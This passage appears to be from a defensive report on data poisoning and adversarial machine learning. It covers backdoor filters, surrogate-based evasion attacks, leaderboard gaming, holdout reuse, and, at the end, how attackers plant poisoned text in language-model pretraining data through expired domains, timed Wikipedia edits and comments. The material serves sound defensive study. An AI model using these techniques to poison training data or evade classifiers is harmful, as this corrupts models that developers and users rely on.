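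Two filters did better than adversarial training here, stopping every attack and leaving accuracy between 91% and 92%. However, Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images, which a real operator wouldn't know. They also describe the setting as ideal for filtering because many poisoned images cluster around the target.

The same filters failed against a backdoor. The attacker stamped a small patch on 5% of the training images. Without a defense, the model misclassified 70% of stamped test images when the patch was a noisy checkerboard and 80% when it was a logo. With the filters, these rates stayed about the same or rose. The filters also discarded useful data, and accuracy on ordinary images dropped from about 92% to between 77% and 81%.

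A simple form of adversarial training, which pastes pieces of other training images into each picture, reduced the success rate of both patches to about 26% and kept accuracy above 91%. Training with patches of random noise instead worked well against the checkerboard but reduced the logo's success rate only to 66%. The defence also has no guarantee, so an operator can know how well it works only against attacks that somebody has tried.

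### How many labels it takes to flip a prediction

An operator deciding whether to discard suspect labels may care most about a few predictions. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how many training labels an attacker would have to change to flip a given prediction. If that number is larger than the number of suspect labels, the operator can keep those labels without risk to that prediction.

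Researchers have proved that finding the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change to get a given input misclassified is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large dataset. They calculate a range instead. For the upper end, they add many copies of the input to the training data with the wrong label, train a classifier, and count the original examples it gets wrong. Changing those examples' labels would make the data fit this classifier perfectly. For the lower end, they split the training set into small parts, find the exact number for each part, and add up the results. Any set of changes that works for the whole dataset must also work within each part, so the sum can't exceed the true minimum.

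On 15 datasets, the average upper end ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training labels. In one case, changing two labels was enough to get a handwritten zero classified as a four. The lower end, which an operator needs to keep suspect labels with confidence, was often close to zero. In a census dataset with 80,136 training examples, it was above zero for only 15% of the test cases, though for 5% of them it exceeded 500.

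Even if the lower end is high, an attacker might flip a real learner's prediction with fewer changes than that. The definition requires a classifier that fits every label in the changed dataset, but most real learners misclassify some training examples. For a set of 11,200 loan records, the upper end averaged 3,548 labels. An older method that exploits knowledge of the victim's classifier found an answer in 60% of cases and proposed changing only 42 labels on average in those cases, but retraining on its changes flipped the prediction less than half of the time.

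The calculation also assumes the attacker can change any label in the dataset. An operator whose records show which labels the intruder could reach can restrict the calculation to those labels. This never lowers the number of changes needed, and for some predictions no combination of changes to the suspect labels will be enough.

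## Training data that were copied but not changed

Suppose an intruder has copied a company's training set, but every file still matches the hash the company stored before the break-in. The intruder has added no poison, so a model trained on the data will be as good as it would have been before. The company has a reason to discard the data only if training on other data would make the copy less useful to the thief.

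A thief can use the copy to train a substitute model, or surrogate, and practise evasion on it. The copy can also help them design poisoned data for a later round of training or learn private facts about people, and it may be worth money to a competitor.

### Practising on a surrogate

A surrogate model is most useful when a failed attempt has serious consequences. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) describes a secure building where a guard photographs each visitor and a face recognition system checks the photograph against a list of people with access. An intruder could try to fool the system by wearing glasses with specially patterned frames. Testing each pair at the door would risk arrest every time, but an intruder with their own model can test the glasses at home and go to the building only when they have a pair that works.

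Replacing the training data would spoil this preparation if inputs that fool one model did not fool another that had learned from different data. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this on the MNIST digits. They split the 60,000 training images into two halves with no image in common. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second. For each network f and test image x, they then looked for the smallest change r that would produce a wrong label l:

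minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximation. The changes it found averaged about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. They tested the altered images on the other two networks, then repeated the test after scaling each change up to 0.1 in the same direction.

| Who reads the altered images | Misread after changes of about 0.06 | Misread after changes of 0.1 |
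|---|---|---|
| A network trained on the same half as the surrogate | 6% or 26% | 96% or 98% |
| A network trained on the other half | 5% to 8% | 22% to 50% |
| Any of the three, with random noise instead | 2% to 3% | About 3% |

If a thief holds the first half and the operator keeps using it, nearly all of the larger changes succeed. If the operator switches to the second half, between a fifth and a half of them still do. That is a considerable reduction, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge, but the thief still succeeds at least eight times as often as random noise does. If a thief can make ten independent attempts, each with a 22% chance of success, at least one will succeed 92% of the time. In practice, the attempts probably aren't entirely independent.

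The operator in this comparison also owns a second dataset as large and as good as the first. Without the theft, they could have trained on all 60,000 images. An operator with no spare data would have to accept a less accurate model to get the same protection.

Changing the model can also help, without discarding any data. In another test, Szegedy and colleagues trained six models on the same images. The most resilient was built on an autoencoder, a network that first learns to compress and reconstruct images. It misclassified between 2% and 34% of the images designed to fool each of the other five. A lightly regularised linear model misclassified 87% of the images designed to fool a more heavily regularised version.

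### Why models share errors

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows two simple classifiers trained on different subsets of MNIST to tell threes from sevens. Their learned weights are similar, so similar inputs will fool them. We can calculate the expected similarity with a little algebra.

Suppose a linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x, and write its weights as

w = w* + e

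Here w* is what the learner would find with unlimited data, and e is the error due to its finite sample. Let k be the squared length of e divided by that of w*. If the operator and the thief train on independent samples, their errors point in unrelated directions. In a space with many dimensions, the cosine of the angle between their weights is then about

1/(1 + k)

A thief who moves an input directly against the surrogate's weights also lowers the real model's score, but a little more slowly than the surrogate's. To cross the real model's boundary, the input must move about 1 + k times as far as it must to cross the surrogate's, or 25% further if k = 0.25. Because k is inversely proportional to the sample size, four times as much data would reduce the extra distance to about 6%. Replacing a stolen training set therefore helps least when the operator has plenty of good data, because the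 new model will be almost the same as the old one.

Increasing the changes from 0.06 to 0.1 probably made such a difference because the smallest successful change moves an image only just across the surrogate's boundary, so a network with a slightly different boundary still classifies it correctly. A thief who expects the operator to retrain can make larger changes than are needed to fool the surrogate.

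Neural networks are not linear, but Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that the decision boundaries of different models were close to each other in every direction they measured. They estimated that the changes that fool a model fill a continuous region of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of this region. They also found situations in which errors do not transfer, so it may be possible to design a model that resists attacks developed on a surrogate, even if a direct attack would still fool it. That would be a reason to redesign the model and keep the data.

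Errors transfer less well when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites a large study in which such targeted attacks did not transfer between network architectures. This is somewhat reassuring for the operator of a system with thousands of possible answers, but not for the operator of a filter that only separates spam from legitimate mail, because the only possible error on a spam message is the one the spammer wants.

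### A surrogate built without the victim's data

An attacker may not need to steal anything to attack a model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on a network hosted by MetaMind, an online service that trained models for its customers. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST images, and the service trained a classifier with 94.97% accuracy without revealing its design or parameters. They then acted as an attacker who could only submit images to the classifier and see the labels it assigned.

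This attacker began with 100 digits, handwritten on a laptop's trackpad, and worked as follows:

1. The attacker asks MetaMind to label the images and trains a surrogate on the answers.
2. For each image, the attacker makes a new one by shifting every pixel slightly, in the direction that most affects the surrogate's output for the assigned label.
3. The attacker adds the new images to the old ones, which doubles the set, and goes back to the first step.

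After six rounds of doubling, the set contained 6,400 images. The surrogate classified only 67% of the test digits correctly, but 78.72% of the altered images prepared on it fooled MetaMind's network. When the attacker started from 150 images in MNIST's test set, which come from the same source as the training data, the rate was 84.24%. The same approach with logistic regression surrogates fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time.

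These rates are not comparable with those of Szegedy and colleagues, because the images here were altered far more, by up to 0.3 per pixel. In the earlier work, random noise of roughly that strength made the six models misread between 3% and 23% of images. Both studies used small images and networks that were simple by today's standards, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to modern systems. The comparison between the two starting sets is still informative. Starting with images from the original source gave the attacker an advantage of less than six percentage points over starting with a hundred trackpad scribbles.

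Stolen data would still save such an attacker some work. Papernot and colleagues also tried to train surrogates on random noise labelled by the victim, but the surrogates failed to learn. The attacker needs realistic inputs, and a stolen training set contains thousands of them. These inputs remain useful after the operator retrains on fresh data, because the attacker can submit them to the new model and get new labels.

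The case for replacing copied data is therefore strongest when the attacker cannot query the model freely, as at the guarded door, because the thief's surrogate then gives them something they couldn't easily get otherwise. If the operator retrained on fresh data, the thief would be in the same position as an attacker who builds a surrogate from their own data and who, according to *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, relies "somewhat on luck". Cutting the chance of success from 98% to 43% could be enough to deter a thief if each failure may end in arrest. But this assumes that the operator has fresh data of the same quality and that the thief cannot collect similar faces elsewhere.

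### Planning the next poisoning

A thief who later gains write access can use the copy to plan what to write. Nelson's experiments on the Abilene network suggest how much knowledge of the traffic helps an attacker. An attacker who added 10% to the average traffic made the detector miss 28% of floods if they could see one link, and 38% if they knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. A stolen record of past traffic would not show future traffic, so it would help the attacker less than full knowledge.

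Retraining on fresh data barely reduces this advantage as long as the new data resemble the old. To place points at the edge of the spherical intrusion detector's accepted region, for example, an attacker has to know where the centre is. If the operator replaces 1,000 training points with 1,000 new ones from the same traffic, the centre typically moves by

√(2/1,000), or about 4.5%

of a point's typical distance from it. A thief who still has the old centre can aim about 5% short of the edge and will usually remain inside the new sphere. Each attack point then has about 5% less effect.

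Discarding the copied points without replacing them would help the attacker far more than it would hinder them, since deleting half of the clean points halves the attacker's work. If there is good evidence that nobody changed the copied data, the operator would do better to keep them as a trusted set and use them to check new data.

### Private facts and commercial value

If the stolen records contain medical histories or private messages, retraining the model without them does not protect the people in them from the thief, who can read the records directly. It may stop the model from revealing the records to other people in its answers, and deleting the operator's own copy would keep a second thief from taking it. Both may be good reasons to delete sensitive data, but they applied equally before the theft.

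The same applies to commercial value. Once competitors have the data, they can train on them whatever the owner does. The owner can regain a lead by collecting new data that the competitors lack, but discarding the old data as well would shrink that lead.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor hires specialists such as doctors, scientists and lawyers to help AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train their models. In 2026 it confirmed a security breach, which Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* links to an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services. Mercor said that it was one of thousands of companies affected and that an outside firm was investigating.

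It is less clear what the attackers took. A hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and posted samples of what it said was stolen material. According to Mint, the samples referred to Slack data and ticketing data. They also included two videos that purportedly showed conversations between Mercor's AI systems and its contractors. Mercor's spokesperson did not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' or contractors' data. The attackers may therefore have copied training data, but neither the company's statement nor the samples establish that they did.

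Unnamed people told WIRED that Meta had paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely and that other large AI developers were reconsidering theirs. A pause stops new data from passing through a supplier that may still be insecure, but it doesn't settle what to do with data already delivered. Mint reports no customer that discarded such data or retrained a model. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion. According to the article's headline, Mercor had lost Meta because of the breach.

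A customer in this position also has to find out whether the intruder could change the data as well as copy them. Malicious code in a tool that runs on a company's own machines can often do both. Customers who kept hashes of each delivery can check their own copies, but for data received after the intruder arrived, they need the supplier to show that the data were sound before delivery.

### What an operator can keep secret

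In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle now named after him. Nelson words the principle as a rule that a system's security should not rely on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Cryptographers follow it by publishing their algorithms and keeping only a key secret. Nelson applies it to machine learning by assuming that the attacker knows the algorithm and can find out something about the training data.

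Replacing a copied training set restores less secrecy than replacing a stolen cryptographic key. The key's owner can generate another at random, so the old key reveals nothing about the new one. A new training set has to resemble the old one because both describe the same mail or traffic, and the more accurately they describe it, the more the thief already knows about the replacement.

Nelson still regards it as an open question which components of a learner can usefully be kept secret. He considers several candidates:

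- The training data are the obvious one, but in the settings he studied the attacker supplies some of them, and often a similar dataset is enough to approximate the model.
- The learning algorithm may be hard to hide, because only a few common ones suit any given task.
- Tuning parameters and details of the model's structure may be easier to hide, but an attacker can sometimes infer them from the model's answers or manage without them.

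He also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming an attacker with no limits, since doing so reveals little about realistic attacks and may make learning look hopeless. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, an operator should not depend on a secret but can still keep one. Even a secret that only delays an attacker may be worth having if keeping it takes little effort.

### Keeping some features in reserve

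In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue that the right kind of secrecy helps an operator notice an attack and recover from it, even if it does nothing to prevent one. They object to the common advice to put as much information as possible into a model, because an attacker who probes such a model eventually learns to imitate legitimate inputs in every respect. The operator can then no longer separate attacks from legitimate data when retraining.

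One test used recordings of mouse movements by people and bots. A strict classifier, which accepted only inputs close to known human movements, let 88% of attack inputs through, compared with 99% for an ordinary one. But attacks on the strict classifier more often showed the attacker where the legitimate data were, because 23% of them fell among those data, compared with 1% of attacks on the ordinary classifier.

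Their remedy is to leave some informative features out of the deployed model. They removed a random half of the features from five datasets, trained a model on the rest, and let a simulated attacker probe it until about 99% of the attack inputs got through. They then tried the same inputs on a second model trained only on the removed features.

| Dataset | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with half of them | Attack inputs that also pass the hidden model |
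|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Mouse movements | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Phishing pages | 93.1% | 89.4% | 47% |
| Handwritten zeros and eights | 97.1% | 95.1% | 32% |
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 99.5% | 94.9% | 32% |

For the phishing pages, the operator gives up 3.7 points of accuracy and gets a second model that catches 53% of the attacks the first one misses. An unusual number of disagreements between the two models would also be a sign that an attack is under way.

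Sethi and colleagues argue that this does not directly violate Kerckhoffs' principle, because the attacker may know that all the features exist and is wrong only about which ones matter. However, their simulated attacker had never seen the training data. A thief with a copy that includes every feature could train a model on it and learn which features distinguish legitimate pages from phishing pages.

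A page that imitates a legitimate one in all 46 of the phishing dataset's features would probably pass both models, if it still works as a phishing page. The thief therefore wouldn't have to work out which 23 features the operator is using, out of more than eight trillion possible combinations. Read access thus seriously weakens this defence. Fresh examples with the same 46 features wouldn't repair it, because the same features would still matter. The operator would need to measure features that the stolen files don't contain, and could add them to the old examples where the original pages are still available.

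### Models that keep changing

Most models stop learning before they go into service, so an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it indefinitely. Goodfellow gives the example of an image classifier that is wrong 2% of the time. An attacker who submits ordinary test images needs about 50 attempts on average to find an error. If they can make 10,000 attempts, they can repeat the error in the remaining 9,950, for an error rate above 99%. To keep that rate to 5%, the classifier would have to be wrong on only about one ordinary image in 10,000. An attacker with a good surrogate may be able to find the mistake in private and skip most of the search.

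He proposes a model that keeps changing after it goes into service. He says that the article presents no results and that its simple example is not meant as a real security measure. If the idea worked, the thief could infer less about the model in use at any moment from a copy of the training data, and the operator could keep the data.

How much less useful the copied data become to an adversary depends on how the model changes. In the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, a network of a different size, trained on different data, still misread 22% of the more heavily altered images, so repeated retraining on similar data would leave some of the same mistakes in place. Learning from inputs received in service would change the model more, but it would also let anyone who can submit an input poison the model, as with the intrusion detector that retrained on its own traffic. Goodfellow himself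 notes that updates can often ruin a model and that nobody can yet verify in advance that a training algorithm will keep producing reliable models.

An operator could avoid that risk by training several models on trusted data beforehand and choosing one at random for each input. But Goodfellow points out that randomness alone is a weak defence if the probabilities stay fixed, because the attacker can look for an input that fools most of the models and submit it repeatedly.

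## Data that an attacker has questioned repeatedly

An attacker with query access can use the answers to train a surrogate, as in the attack on MetaMind's classifier. The answers can also make the data less useful to the operator, even though the records don't change.

Held-out sets are the data most at risk. A held-out set is the labelled examples that an operator keeps out of training to measure the accuracy of finished models. Suppose a firm invites suppliers to submit spam filters. It tests each filter on the same 10,000 held-out messages, half of them spam, tells the supplier the score, and plans to buy the highest-scoring filter.

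### A high score from random guesses

A dishonest supplier can get a high score without knowing anything about spam. They submit a program that labels messages at random, though it always gives the same message the same label. It will score close to 50%, typically half a point above or below. If it scores below 50%, the supplier reverses all its labels, which puts it above. After this step the programs average 50.4% on the held-out messages. The supplier does the same with many programs and then submits a filter that takes a majority vote among them:

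| Random programs in the vote | Accuracy on the held-out messages | Accuracy on new messages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 50% |

Each score reveals a tiny amount about the labels of these 10,000 messages. The vote combines this information, which doesn't apply to any other message. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, credits Blum and Hardt with the observation that competitors can do well on a leaderboard using only its feedback, without looking at the training data.

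A model's score on n held-out examples is normally within about 1/√n of its true accuracy, but only if nobody used those examples to choose the model. This guarantee no longer holds once someone chooses questions about the examples based on earlier answers. Smith shows that after k exact answers the error can be on the order of √(k/n). If the answers have enough decimal places, two questions can be enough to produce a large error. The digits of the first answer can encode the entire held-out set, and the attacker can then ask about a rule that gives 1 for exactly those examples and 0 for everything else.

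Honest competitors who keep every change that raises their score also fit their models to the test set, though more slowly than an attacker does. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of competitions run by the company Kaggle, in which participants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a fixed test set. At the end, Kaggle evaluates each participant's best entries on a second test set that nobody has used. Comparing the two sets of scores often reveals significant overfitting, meaning that the models have adapted to chance patterns in the first test set.

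Kaggle's rule amounts to no longer using the first test set for evaluation. An operator can still add the set to the training data, because nobody has altered it.

### An experiment with nothing to find

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, showed how an ordinary analysis can go wrong in this way. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 attributes each, all drawn independently from a bell curve, and labelled every example +1 or −1 at random. No classifier can be right more than half of the time on new examples of this kind. They put half of the examples in a training set and half in a held-out set, and then followed a common recipe:

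1. Compute each attribute's correlation with the label, once on each set.
2. Keep the attribute if the two correlations have the same sign and both are at least 0.01 in size, which is about what chance typically produces.
3. From these, pick the k attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set.
4. Build a classifier in which the chosen attributes vote, each in the direction of its correlation.
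5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the held-out set.

With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets, averaged over 100 runs. On fresh data it scored 50%.

About 500 of 10,000 meaningless attributes will pass the second step by luck, even though the step looks like a sensible precaution. Their average correlation on the held-out set will be about 0.015. One such correlation is negligible, but a vote of 500 such attributes is enough to produce the 63%. Because the held-out set was used to help choose the attributes, it could no longer provide a fair test of the result.

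Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout. The analyst can explore the training set freely but can reach the held-out set only through the program. Each question asks for the average of some quantity, such as a model's accuracy. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give the procedure:

1. The program computes the average on both sets.
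2. It compares the difference with a threshold, to which it has added a little random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the average from the training set.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the average from the held-out set with random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

In the third step, the analyst receives a number they could have computed alone, so they learn only that the two sets roughly agree. In the fourth step, the noise provides differential privacy, which keeps later questions from depending too closely on particular examples.

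For the experiment, Dwork and colleagues set the threshold at 0.04. A meaningless attribute's correlations with the label in the training and held-out sets typically differ by about 0.014, so the program nearly always returned the training value, and the held-out set had little influence on which attributes the analyst chose. The finished classifier still did well on the training set, but its accuracy on the held-out set was close to 50%. This gap exceeded the threshold, so the program reported the lower figure. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

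In theory, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that overfit the training set is at most about the square of that size. But the constants in the proof are very large. To answer 1,000 questions, ten of which overfit, to within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence, the proof requires about 17 million held-out examples. Giving every question its own fresh examples would take about 530,000. The experiment needed only 10,000 because Dwork and colleagues chose settings below those the proof requires.

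An attacker can also use up the budget deliberately. A model that memorises the training set and guesses everywhere else scores 100% on the training set and 50% on the held-out set, so each such submission uses up one unit of the budget. With a budget of ten, ten such submissions force the operator to retire the held-out set.

### A fresh part or added noise

An operator who expects k questions can split the n examples into k parts and discard each part after one use. Each answer then rests on n/k examples and has an error of about

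1/√(n/k) = √(k/n)

Alternatively, the operator can answer every question from all n examples and add noise of typical size s. More noise makes each answer less accurate but also less revealing. One answer reveals an amount proportional to 1/(ns), and under differential privacy the combined effect of k answers grows only with √k. The total error is therefore about

s + √k/(ns)

The two terms are equal when s = k^(1/4)/√n, which is also the order of the resulting error. The table compares the methods for a million examples and 10,000 questions, leaving out constants, and leaving out logarithms except in the first row:

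| Method | Error grows as | Error in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answers to questions fixed in advance | √(log k/n) | 0.003 |
| Exact answers to questions chosen adaptively | at least √(k/n) | 0.1 |
| A fresh part for each question | √(k/n) | 0.1 |
| Noise added to each answer | k^(1/4)/√n | 0.01 |

In the worst case, splitting the data is no more accurate than answering exactly. But with splitting, the operator knows how large the error can be, whereas exact answers seem accurate even when the attacker has made them misleading.

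When the constants in the bounds are included, splitting the data sometimes gives a better guarantee than adding noise. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) found that the proven bounds for noise beat those for splitting only when the dataset and the number of rounds are both large. In the case above, the paper's improved formula for noise guarantees an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, compared with about 0.25 for splitting. With 10,000 examples and ten questions, splitting guarantees an error of about 0.055, while the bound for noise is above 0.1. A small operator who expects few questions should therefore use fresh data for each one.

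The number of parts the data must be split into depends on how often the questions change in response to answers. If an analyst asks 9,999 fixed questions and then one that depends on the answers, two parts are enough. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) tested a smaller case, with 400 fixed questions followed by an adaptive one, and splitting gave the lowest error on the last question. If an attacker adapts each question to the previous answer, the operator needs a new part every time. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) points out that if the data arrive gradually, the operator may also have to wait for the next part.

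Rogers and colleagues also propose a compromise called Guess and Check. The operator splits the data in two, uses one part to guess each answer and its margin of error however they like, and checks the guess against the other part. Correct guesses reveal little about the second part, so the operator can keep using it for a long time. Each failed guess widens the margins for later answers. The method works well with ordinary analysts, but an attacker will look for questions on which the guesses fail.

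All of these error rates depend on assumptions that an operator has to check:

- The examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.
- Every question asks for the average of a quantity between 0 and 1. The rates don't cover other requests, such as requests to delete records, which people can also choose in the light of earlier answers.
- The attacker learns about the held-out set only through the answers. If a thief copies the set, adding noise to the answers no longer protects it.
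- The number k includes questions from everyone who might share answers, so an attacker with a hundred accounts counts as one person.

Adding noise later also can't undo what the operator's earlier exact answers revealed. So an operator who discovers months of probing has to find a new test set.

The noise must be hard for the attacker to predict. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an attacker with unlimited computing power can defeat any method that makes no random choices after roughly n questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Methods with random noise can answer about n² questions. Their attacker keeps a list of every dataset consistent with the answers so far and picks questions for which any accurate answer rules out a large share of the list. Against an attacker with realistic computing power, the operator can derive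 the noise from the data cryptographically and still answer about n² questions.

### Answering only yes or no

The firm buying a spam filter could reveal much less by not returning a score for every submission. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a method for running leaderboards, releases a new score only if a submission improves significantly on the best so far. If the firm started from 50% and required an improvement of one percentage point, about 98% of the random programs would get no new score, and the supplier wouldn't know which ones to reverse.

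*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that modify themselves and test each change on the same benchmark. The agent learns only whether a change passed, and the method, REUSE, divides its allowance for error among all possible sequences of decisions.

A rough calculation shows why this saves so much data. Suppose the firm accepts or rejects 1,000 filters and stops after the fifth acceptance. A supplier's next filter can depend only on the decisions so far, so only about 8 trillion different filters could ever be submitted. The held-out set needs to grow only with the logarithm of that number, so about 1,640 messages are enough to keep the chance at 5% that any submitted filter scores ten points or more above its true accuracy. With fresh messages for each filter, the firm would need about half a million. The drawback is that honest suppliers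 get almost no help in improving their filters.

Other designers still discard data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that fixes each proposed update before collecting a fresh sample to test it on. The method doesn't allow unrestricted reuse of a sample.

Years of research on public benchmarks suggest that reuse does less harm than the worst case. Researchers have repeatedly used the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, another collection of labelled photographs. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets by the original procedures, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes the drop largely to a slight difference in the distribution of the new images, and little of it to overfitting to the old test sets. But these results offer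 little reassurance to an operator who expects a supplier like the one with the random programs, because that supplier wants only a high score, while the researchers were trying to build accurate models.

### Retiring a summary once it has given an answer

The same choice arises for the random numbers used in programs that monitor heavy traffic. A streaming algorithm reads each item once and keeps only a small summary. Suppose a server watches for floods by estimating the sum of the squared message counts of all senders, which becomes large when a few senders dominate. To save memory, it assigns each sender +1 or −1 at random, keeps a running total of the signs of arriving messages, and squares the total. On average, this square equals the sum of the squared counts.

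An attacker who sees the estimate after each message can work out which senders have opposite signs. They then send a million messages from each of two such senders, alternating between them. The total barely changes, while the true sum of squares grows by about two trillion. A real program would average many totals, so the attacker would need to ask more questions.

*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer et al., 2020) deals with this by retiring summaries. The program runs several copies of the summary on the same stream, each with independent random numbers, but only one copy is active at a time. The program keeps its published answer unchanged while that answer is close enough to the active copy's estimate. Once the two differ too much, the program publishes a new answer, retires the active copy and switches to the next. The attacker therefore learns something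 about a copy's random numbers only when the program is about to stop using that copy.

The number of copies depends on how often the published answer has to change. If a quantity only grows, from one to a billion, and the program updates its answer after each 10% increase, it needs about 220 copies. All of them must run from the start, because a copy that begins later has missed part of the stream. If the quantity can fall as well as rise, the answer may change far more often.

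In *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020), Hassidim and colleagues keep using the copies and use differential privacy to combine their estimates, so the published answer reveals little about any one copy's random numbers. As with held-out data, the loss of privacy grows only with the square root of the number of answers, so the program needs fewer copies when the answer changes often. In *A Framework for Adversarial Streaming via Differential Privacy and Difference Estimators* (2021), Attias, Cohen and colleagues combined this approach with another to get the advantages of both.

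### Retraining on the attacker's probes

An operator could also train on the inputs that an attacker submits. *Classifier Evasion* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) leaves open whether a classifier that retrains on an attacker's queries will converge to the right boundary, or whether the attacker can mislead and evade it at the same time.

The answer depends heavily on how the operator labels the probes. Suppose a filter rates messages from 0 to 100 for suspicious content, and that the messages above 55 really are spam. The filter has learned from no legitimate message above 30 and no spam below 90, so it puts its boundary halfway between them, at 60. An attacker searches for the boundary by repeatedly halving the range, with probes at 50, 75, 62.5, 56.3, 59.4 and 60.9. The filter accepts the first, fourth and fifth, so the attacker sends spam rated 59.4. The operator notices the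 search and has three options:

| Treatment of the six probes | New boundary | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 60 | Accepts spam between 55 and 60 |
| Label them all as spam | 40 | Rejects legitimate mail between 40 and 55 |
| Label each one correctly | 53.1 | Rejects legitimate mail between 53.1 and 55 |

The attacker's messages, correctly labeled, are exactly the examples the filter lacked. But if the operator labels everything from a suspicious account as spam, the filter becomes worse than it was before. Nelson and colleagues warn that the resulting false alarms are themselves an attack on the learner. An attacker who knows that the operator does this can send ordinary mail from an account that looks malicious.

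Correct labels do not always make an attacker's data safe to train on, as the dictionary mailing showed. In the six-probe example, however, a single boundary perfectly separates spam from legitimate mail, so correctly labelled probes can only narrow down where that boundary lies.

Kloft and Laskov's spherical detector retrains without labels. The distance that accepted probes can move its boundary depends on the attacker's share of the traffic. An operator without the staff to label probes could therefore limit how many inputs from any one source enter the training set, though an attacker with many accounts can get around this limit.

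## Web text in which a few unknown documents are poisoned

The developer of a language model often cannot tell who wrote its training text, whereas the operator of a spam filter can usually trace a message to an account, even if the attacker has many accounts. A language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its first and longest stage of training, pretraining, uses billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web. Anyone who can publish on the web can add text to this corpus, so strictly speaking nearly all of it is suspect, and a developer who discarded everything suspect would have almost nothing left to train on. The developer therefore needs a narrower rule for what to discard, and usually has to choose it without knowing whether anyone has poisoned the data.

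### How an outsider gets text into the corpus

An attacker who posts something online can't be sure that a particular dataset will include it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two weaknesses that make inclusion much more likely.

Content can change after a dataset's maintainers have indexed it. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would be too expensive or would raise copyright or privacy problems. Each user downloads the images from the original sites. But domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired name decides what later users receive from it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that control of at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied would cost no more than $60 a year. One collection of 747 million images took nearly a year to compile, so when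 it came out, 0.1% of it was already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and in six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 of the 400 million images (0.00025%) in their own copy of a dataset. This was enough to make the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had already attacked two of the datasets this way and found none.

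The other weakness is that some datasets come from snapshots taken on a known schedule. Wikipedia's volunteers reverse most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably be gone before anyone copies the page. But Wikipedia's scheduled snapshots copy articles in a predictable order. An edit made shortly before an article's turn can enter the snapshot and stay there permanently, even if a volunteer soon reverses it on the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, and into 0.95% to 25.3% of articles in other languages, depending on the language. They made no edits, and expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

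Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined comment sections, which let outsiders add text to a much wider range of sites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies, and ran the pages through the filters that developers use to prepare training text:

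| Stage | Pages left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3,400 |
| The planted comment survives when software extracts the text | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 704 |
| The page passes checks for English | 284 |
| The page passes a quality filter | 134 |

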